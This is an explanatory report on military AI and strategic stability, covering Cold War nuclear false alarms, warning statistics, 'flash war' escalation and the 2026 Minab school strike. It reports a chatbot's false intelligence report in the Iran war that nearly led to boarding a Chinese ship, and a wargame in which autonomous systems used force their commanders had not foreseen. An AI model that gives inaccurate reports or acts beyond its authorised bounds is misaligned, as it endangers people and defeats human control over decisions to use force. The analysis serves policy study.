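# Military AI, strategic shocks and the timing of arms control

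## What strategic stability is and what would count as a shock

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first in a crisis or build up arms in peacetime. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when each superpower was acquiring weapons that could destroy the other's nuclear forces before those forces could be launched. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read sensor data, suggest targets, steer weapons and protect computer networks. Three claims about the consequences recur in the policy debate. The first is that military AI can cause strategic shocks, meaning sudden events that change what rival powers believe about their security. The second is that rules are developing more slowly than the danger, and the third is that states tend to reach meaningful agreements only after a crisis.

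If AI can cause a shock, no rules will be in place to prevent it, and governments agree on rules only after something has gone badly wrong, then a disaster will come before any agreement. But each of these claims could be true without the others. Military AI could be capable of starting a war, and governments could still agree on limits in time. Rules could lag far behind the technology without its harms ever spreading beyond the battlefield. And crises could explain the nuclear treaties of the last century even if we can infer little from that history about software.

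Specialists disagree about the links too. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), wrote that political and diplomatic responses are "failing to keep pace". Researchers at Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, think people overstate this problem. They focus on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which they consider slow enough that an agreement reached now would still apply to capabilities in flux for years. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use, which depends on the target, the damage and the casualties. However, the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for error and misperception. The finding is informed opinion based on interviews, a workshop and scenario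 exercises.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to define strategic stability as a situation in which no country had a reason to be the first to launch a nuclear attack, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019). Officials have since used the phrase more loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reported three senses in use, the broadest of which covers peaceful and harmonious relations generally. The narrowest combines crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force.

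Acton would use a still narrower definition, counting only the incentives that come from fear of an enemy's first strike. That excludes a state that attacks because it expects to win. AI might encourage either kind of attack, so the wider definition, which ignores motive, is more useful here.

Both parts of strategic stability depend on whether nuclear forces can survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks provide it because an attacker cannot easily find them. Counterforce means attacks aimed at an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Payne (2021) describes a Cold War view that weapons with the explosive power, accuracy and speed for counterforce were destabilizing, as were missile defences, because both could weaken retaliation. Acton adds precise conventional weapons to the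 list.

He also treats the two parts as one problem on different timescales. A government that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put Chinese nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. In August 1978 the United States dispersed aircraft from five bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast.

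Whether AI has already set off an arms race is a separate question that depends on spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires the military budgets of two or more rivals to grow by more than 10% a year, against a norm of 4 to 5%. In 2020 AI research took about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. For fiscal 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) puts the budget line for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion, or about 1.3% of the total, most of it for uncrewed aircraft and vessels. The two figures cover different things, but both are small. The whole US defence budget grew by 13% in fiscal 2026. One year's growth in one country does not meet Wallace's test, though several such years, matched by a rival, might.

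The concept has had critics from the start. Some object that wars begin for political reasons and that the characteristics of missiles have very little influence. Acton accepts this, and claims only that once relations are near breaking point, nobody should feel pushed to fire out of fear that the other side will. Many Chinese writers doubt that the classic concept fits a relationship as unequal as that between China and the United States. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Washington pursued stability and nuclear coercion at the same time, though the two often conflict. For AI, the most important weakness may be one that Acton identifies in the Cold War models. Analysts calculated what they could count, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, but left out the pressure, misperception and bad advice that software advising commanders would reduce or worsen.

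### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory behind crisis stability in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack (1958)*, a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict (1980 edition)*. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can guess this, which gives him a reason to shoot even sooner. Each may strike because he fears that the other is about to, even if neither wants a fight.

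Schelling then asked whether two calculating opponents would reason their way into war like this, and concluded that they mostly would not. In his model, each side has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If both chances are low, each side can see that peace is still the better choice, and fear of the other does not add to the risk of war. If one side's chance passes a threshold, which depends on how much a surprise attack would gain, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well. In Schelling's worked example, peace held when each side's chance was 20%, but both sides attacked when one side's chance was 80% and the other's was 20%.

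When warning systems are fallible, each side's fear of attack increases the other's. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and with the same equipment, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. A more worried government will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to act on weaker evidence too, even though neither has decided to start a war.

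Schelling concluded that a country can benefit from improving its enemy's warning system, because the enemy's false alarms endanger both sides. He also concluded that better equipment does not always help, because some improvements change the trade-off so that both sides accept more false alarms. This second conclusion challenges the argument that AI will make warning safer by making it more accurate.

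### Shocks, battlefield harm and near-misses

*Known Unknowns* (Freier 2008), which Nathan Freier wrote while at the US Army War College, defines a strategic shock as an event that forces a sudden, unanticipated change in how a single defence ministry sees threats, its own vulnerability and the right response. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 surprised Washington but was not a shock in this sense, because American planners had long prepared for that sort of war. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock because they overturned American defence priorities. For stability between rivals, the test is whether an event changes what the rival powers believe about their security.

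Freier also separates threats of "purpose", which come from hostile design, from threats of "context", which do not. The division between intentional and accidental shocks is similar. A shock is intentional if someone chose it and accidental if no one did. Nikita Khrushchev's decision in 1962 to put Soviet missiles in Cuba produced an intentional shock. Acton notes that Khrushchev acted partly out of fear, having learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. An accidental shock would occur if a warning system reported missiles that did not exist and a leader fired in response, because the leader would have chosen to fire but no one would have chosen the war. This example is hypothetical because no state has yet used nuclear weapons out of fear of an impending nuclear attack.

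An event in war, however terrible, is a strategic shock only if it changes how rival powers judge their own safety. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, records that a strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Harm on that scale matters whether or not the strike was a strategic shock.

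A near-miss is an event that could have led to war or catastrophe but did not. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a Cold War case in which observers mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet nuclear bombing raid. A near-miss can become a shock if leaders learn of it and it frightens them enough. Many stay secret for years, so they change no one's beliefs at the time.

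### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives one estimate that the American system has about 250 separate systems. Satellites with infrared sensors detect missile launches, and ground-based radars track the incoming missiles. An assessment system combines the data, using two independent sources that work on different physical principles so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be mistaken for an attack.

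If the system signals an attack, the President joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other commanders, who explain the threat and the options. The President can pick a prepared plan from the satchel known as the "football" or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command for another. The President needs no one else's agreement to give the order, but must prove their identity with codes on a personal card. The order then goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and from there to the bombers, submarines and missile silos.

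In a companion paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service puts a missile's flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the US coast. Detection, assessment, communication and launch must all fit within that time if the United States is to fire before the attack lands. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the President less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide.

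The 10-minute figure applies only to a prompt launch. A President can also wait, because submarines would probably survive a first strike. Defenders of the present arrangements stress, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, that nothing obliges a President to launch at once. Critics answer that having the option of a prompt launch creates pressure to use it on uncertain evidence. How much AI matters in those 10 minutes depends a good deal on which side is right.

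### Where AI enters

AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so its effect on stability depends on how it is used, and four uses matter most. Nearly all the public evidence about them is American. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, observed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that states guard the details of how their armed forces use AI.

In sensing and warning, AI would sort satellite and radar data and separate real launches from false ones. Agahi describes existing US early warning as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks, and in September 2026 the Pentagon's innovation unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other data. If one program merged those streams before a person saw them, it could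 weaken the check that independent sensors provide. For now the work is limited. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear operations were a lower priority for AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

*Decision support* software sorts information or proposes actions while a person formally decides. It is by far the most widespread of the four. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which takes in data from more than 150 sources, marks possible targets and recommends weapons for them. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 users in March 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official's claim of over 100,000 by September, though the two counts may define users differently. Maven now also supports logistics and budgeting (Edwards,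 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). US forces used it in the Iran war, where it reportedly helped them process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir says people still select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have long accepted this for close defence of ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles, where people react too slowly. It is harder to tell whether such systems are used more widely. Drone budgets are a poor guide, because a drone is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot steers it remotely or if it homes in on a target a person has picked.

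Scharre and Depp report work on using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications networks from cyberattack. Governments disclose far less about their offensive cyber operations, so outsiders cannot tell how widely AI is used in them. Such operations could undermine stability because a country that finds an intruder in its command network may not be able to tell espionage from preparation for a first strike.

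### Forms of arms control, and when the clock starts

Arms control here means any agreed limit on weapons or their use. Schelling insisted that it need not involve trust or goodwill. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization (2005)*, a reprint of his 1960 essay, he described it as military cooperation with potential enemies that can improve a country's own position.

Arms control ranges in strength from binding treaties to political statements. New START, a binding treaty, limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026 without a successor. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in 2024, both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its own account of the meeting. Vaddi called that a win but would not call it an agreement. One government's promise, like the American commitment of 2022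 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, becomes arms control only when others match it, as Britain and France did later that year. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon.

Some limits are also much easier to check than others. Inspectors can count missiles, but Schelling doubted that anyone could enforce a deal on how cautiously each side reads its warning data, because that depends on how people will weigh evidence in a future emergency. A limit on how far commanders rely on software has the same problem.

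A governance lag is the time from a stated starting point, either a weapon's first use or a triggering event, to an agreement that limits the weapon. The choice of starting point can change the length of the lag a lot. The Biden-Xi statement came two years after the American promise of 2022, three years after a US commission on AI recommended restrictions in its final report, and seven years after the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. The seven-year figure is a bad comparison because Maven finds conventional targets and the statement covers only nuclear decisions. The choice matters even more for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The lag there is already decades long if it starts with the first automatic ship defences, but its length is uncertain if it starts with the first autonomous attack on people, because experts still dispute when that happened.

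## False alarms and automated reactions as causes of accidental war

No government has started a nuclear war by accident, so most of the evidence on how one could begin comes from near-misses. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because declassified memos and official inquiries cover them almost minute by minute. The Soviet alarm of 1983 is more famous, but far fewer documents about it are public.

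### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed satellite and radar data. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and to the Pentagon and its backup site. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described how these command posts handled a warning. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the President, but nobody had called one when the report was written.

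In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers routinely held conferences at the lowest level, 3,703 about harmless events and 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four warnings reached the middle level. One came on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, a White House military aide, joined the call at 4 a.m. Odom (1979) noted that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile.

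On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, got into the live warning display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, and its staff could not immediately tell they were simulated. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. A threat assessment conference ruled the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the moment the test data appeared.

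*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters had taken off, and that the President's airborne command post had taken off without him. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's version is more likely to be right because, although he had reasons to be reassuring, he was writing a top-secret memo to a President who could check it.

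A chip worth less than 50 cents caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip began replacing some zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC called NORAD, whose screens were clear because they received their data by another route. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

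Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had recognized the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and they differed from post to post. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. Well after the officers had stopped believing the data, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off in response. Hart and Goldwater accepted this as a way of closing the incident. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) and was not persuaded. He thinks the officers were following checklists that gave them no way to record that they did not trust the machine.

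Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft and kept them on alert for 17 minutes.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him about receiving a 3 a.m. call that reported 250 missiles, then a second that reported 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June fits better, given the hour and the chip's tendency to produce 2s. If that date is right, the warning was still moving up the chain of command after the duty officers had dismissed it.

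Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, since people had caught the machines' errors. GAO, Congress's audit office, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both views could be right, because the crews never came close to attacking anyone, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger" after the first alarm. NORAD built a separate test site for $16 million, changed the filler message and added a screen that showed what it was sending to others. In 1985 GAO found that false warnings were continuing.

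### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite network. The system reported one American missile launch, then others, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, traced the probable cause to sunlight. The sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds probably reflected light into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out natural light, but near the equinox that angle let in far more of it.

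Petrov decided that the alarm was false, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. There is no public log of how many minutes he took. Ground radars could have settled the question, but only about 15 minutes after the satellites first reported a launch. He was right, but he had to rely on a belief about how a war would start, which was a weaker argument than the Americans had in 1980, when they could see that their sensors were detecting nothing.

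Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say he saved the world single-handed. Several levels of command stood between his bunker and any decision, and the Soviet Union had designed its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. If his superiors had believed the alarm, they would more likely have readied those forces than fired them. Even that would have been dangerous in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an invasion.

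### Why most alarms are false

People who doubt an alarm usually have statistics on their side. When real attacks are very rare, most alarms will be false even if the equipment is good. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular alarm is real:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm, given an attack) ÷ P(alarm)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms (99 of 10,089) would be real.

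If engineers cut the rate of false alarms tenfold, about 9% of alarms would be real. In a crisis, when a leader might put the chance of attack at 5%, that share would be much higher.

| Chance of a real attack | Alarm is real, with a 10% false-alarm rate | Alarm is real, with a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (ordinary year) | about 1% | about 9% |
| 5% (crisis) | about 34% | about 84% |

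A better warning system produces fewer false alarms, but leaders are more likely to believe each one. A leader who fires on any alarm that is more likely to be real than false would never fire with the worse system, because even in a crisis the chance that an alarm is real is only 34%. With the better system, the same leader would fire on every alarm in a crisis, and about one in six of those alarms would be false. For this leader, the better system raises the yearly chance of firing by mistake from zero to almost 1%.

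The leader with the worse system would also ignore a real attack. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one to be missed. But a country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait, so for it, firing by mistake is the worse error.

Real warnings also contain more information than a yes or no. Two independent sensors that agree are much stronger evidence than one, and 2,020 missiles on a screen mean little if no sensor has detected any. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size. It explains how Schelling could be right that some improvements in warning equipment make war more likely.

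### AI in early warning

Supporters of AI expect it to check one source against another, as the officers did in 1979 and 1980, but faster. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the President. Agahi describes how software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the data that suggest a broken sensor. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks better.

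Past false alarms give a rough idea of where AI would help. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data would have found the error behind the June 1980 false alarms in seconds. But such a program did not require AI, and NORAD fixed the problem with ordinary message checks.

The NORAD false alarm of November 1979 is a harder case. Nobody has ever observed a mass missile attack, so a machine-learning system would have to be trained to recognize one from simulations, and the data on NORAD's screens that morning were a simulation. A model given only those data might well have confirmed the attack, but it would have had a better chance of recognizing the false alarm if it had also received the raw sensor feeds.

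In 1983 the satellite network was new, and its software had no examples of the alignment of sun and cloud that caused the false alarm. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of records of such natural events, as well as a satellite with a different viewing angle. A model trained on those records would probably recognize the 1983 reflection, but it might not recognize a kind of event that nobody has seen before.

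An enemy could also deliberately fool the system. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if stray, erroneous data had come first. Erin Dumbacher argued in *Foreign Affairs*, in an essay summarized in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, that forged evidence could instead make leaders see an attack where there is none. Dumbacher wants people to stay in charge of early warning until engineers can stop AI from generating false information.

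AI may save officials time, but they will not necessarily use it to question whether a warning is real. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), predicts that AI will bring better warning along with faster decisions and new kinds of vulnerability. If commanders come to expect an answer within seconds, a person who wants five minutes to think will slow the system down. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means when leaders have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

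Podvig draws a similar lesson from June 1980. The officers gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see the sensor data that contradicted it. A polished assessment from an AI system would be harder to dismiss, and a call to headquarters would not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse. Keeping the raw data on a separate screen that the AI system does not control would be a sensible precaution.

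The New Republic reports that US forces are building AI into systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch a missile, so that they can act first. A false alarm from such a system would be very hard to disprove, because no missile would be expected to appear on radar yet.

The closest thing so far to an AI false alarm between nuclear powers occurred in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report. The chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the report stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked where the report had come from. Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen of CNN reported the incident, and their account appears in nuclear-news'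 *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", according to Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*. That may be an overstatement, since boarding a ship is not a war, nobody knows how China would have responded, and the account depends on unnamed sources. But officials in 2026 caught the error at a later stage of the response than officers did in 1980. The officers had the contradicting evidence in front of them, while the officials had to look for it.

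### How two automated systems could start a "flash war"

After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. Automation could make such a chain reaction much faster. Writers on autonomous weapons use the term "flash war" for a clash that automated systems on two sides escalate before people can stop it, even though each system works as intended.

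A harmless case from online bookselling shows how automated reactions can escalate. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, perhaps because its owner had more good reviews. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

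Military systems could interact in the same way. Suppose one side's system responds to any hostile act with *a* times as much force, and the other's responds with *b* times as much. The clash dies down if *a* × *b* is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. Neither side can work out the product in advance, because each keeps its own rules secret.

The usual comparison for automated military reactions is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the official American inquiry, an investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Share indexes fell by 5 or 6% within minutes. Then the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices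 began to recover.

The comparison holds in several respects. Rivals had written the programs in secret, the programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow, and nobody intended the result. There was also some deception, since American prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that contributed to the fall.

War differs from stock trading in other respects, some of them reassuring. Missiles and ships take minutes or hours to travel, whereas trades take a fraction of a second. Armed forces can also run out of ammunition, and they have little reason to let a machine respond to everything. But the stock market had an authority that could stop all the traders at once, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Two countries at war have no such authority over them, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. Trading firms can also test their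 programs against real rivals every day, while armed forces meet an enemy's systems only in a crisis.

#### Evidence from Patriot batteries and a wargame

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March one battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the criteria for that classification were too broad, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April a battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and hit a US Navy jet.

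The US Defense Science Board later attributed the shootings partly to base rates. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate was bound to cause deaths.

These were mostly errors by one automated system, not an exchange between two. The closest case to an exchange came between the two shootings, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. The incident did not escalate because both were on the same side and could resolve the mistake afterwards.

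*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND Corporation wargame set in a future Asian crisis. Players represented the United States, China and other countries, all of which had many autonomous systems. Some players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. The systems then used force in a situation their commanders had not foreseen, and their speed led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines may be worse than people at recognizing an opponent's attempt to de-escalate.

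This was a single game, and its designers had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so it cannot show how likely a flash war is. The most useful finding is probably that players deliberately gave up some control because doing so looked tough. A government that promised in peacetime to keep people in charge might do the same in a crisis.

#### The cyber version

Computer networks most resemble the stock market, because attacks and responses travel almost instantly. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University described the danger in proposals covered in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One country's defensive AI could detect suspicious activity and respond automatically, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had found out what happened. If the exchange affected a nuclear command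 network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who took part in the same US-China dialogue, wants only people to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks. Jiang proposes a hotline for incidents.

No automated cyber exchange between two armed forces has been publicly documented, so the danger remains hypothetical. Such an exchange would lead to war only if it convinced a leader that something worse was coming, for instance by shutting down warning sensors during a crisis. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* argues more generally that AI can affect nuclear escalation even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system.

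### Whether careful organizations can prevent such accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody has foreseen. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem, because each one adds complexity and new ways to fail.

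In June 1980, a filler message that NORAD sent to check its own lines produced a false warning of attack. NORAD's attempt to find the fault set off another alarm on 6 June, which the software it had just added to catch the error failed to stop. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, regards the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents. He criticizes officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the system was at fault. Sagan adds that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm. This was plausible, since the launch of four Soviet missiles in an exercise in March 1980 had also led to a threat assessment conference.

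Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, extends the argument to AI. He expects many military uses to remain vulnerable to normal accidents, which would make promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

In reply, researchers point to organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found constant training, several people checking the same thing, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, created after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, is another example. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it. Brown made a similar case for nuclear warning, telling Carter in 1979 that the system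 corrected its errors before they could spread.

The nuclear record supports this reply only weakly. Missile warning systems have existed for about 65 years, and no country has fired nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. But by a standard statistical rule, the yearly chance of such a launch could be anything from zero to nearly 5%. Warning crews have never had to respond to a real nuclear attack, so they get less useful practice than carrier crews, who launch and land real aircraft every day. Safe organizations also reward people who report faults, whereas Soviet investigators tried to blame Petrov.

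A flash war raises a further difficulty because it would come from American and Chinese systems reacting to each other. The US Navy can inspect every valve on its own submarines and retrain every crew, but it cannot inspect a Chinese drone or find out how it will react.

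## The Minab strike and overtrust in machine advice

Having a person make the final decision, the usual remedy for runaway automation, helps only if that person has some reason to doubt the machine's advice and enough time to act on the doubt. A decision-support system can reduce both by putting old and new records into one display, where an outdated entry looks as reliable as a current one, and by producing proposals faster than staff can check them. The best-known case is the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, although people still dispute how much the software contributed.

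The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. CNN has a separate account from three sources of its own.

Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The toll consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed survivors, gives the same total in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults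 killed, 182 in all, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead in total, so the state media figure for children may really be a count of all the dead.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website. Yet the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

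In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded the change in a system not connected to the main database, the officials told Bloomberg. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that analysts looked at the building again in later years but nobody corrected the entry. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2018. Either the targeting images were older than reported or nobody examined them closely.

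In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts could not update every record in time. They began with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, and left fixed sites until last, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse with planned targets, especially when a country chooses to start the operation.

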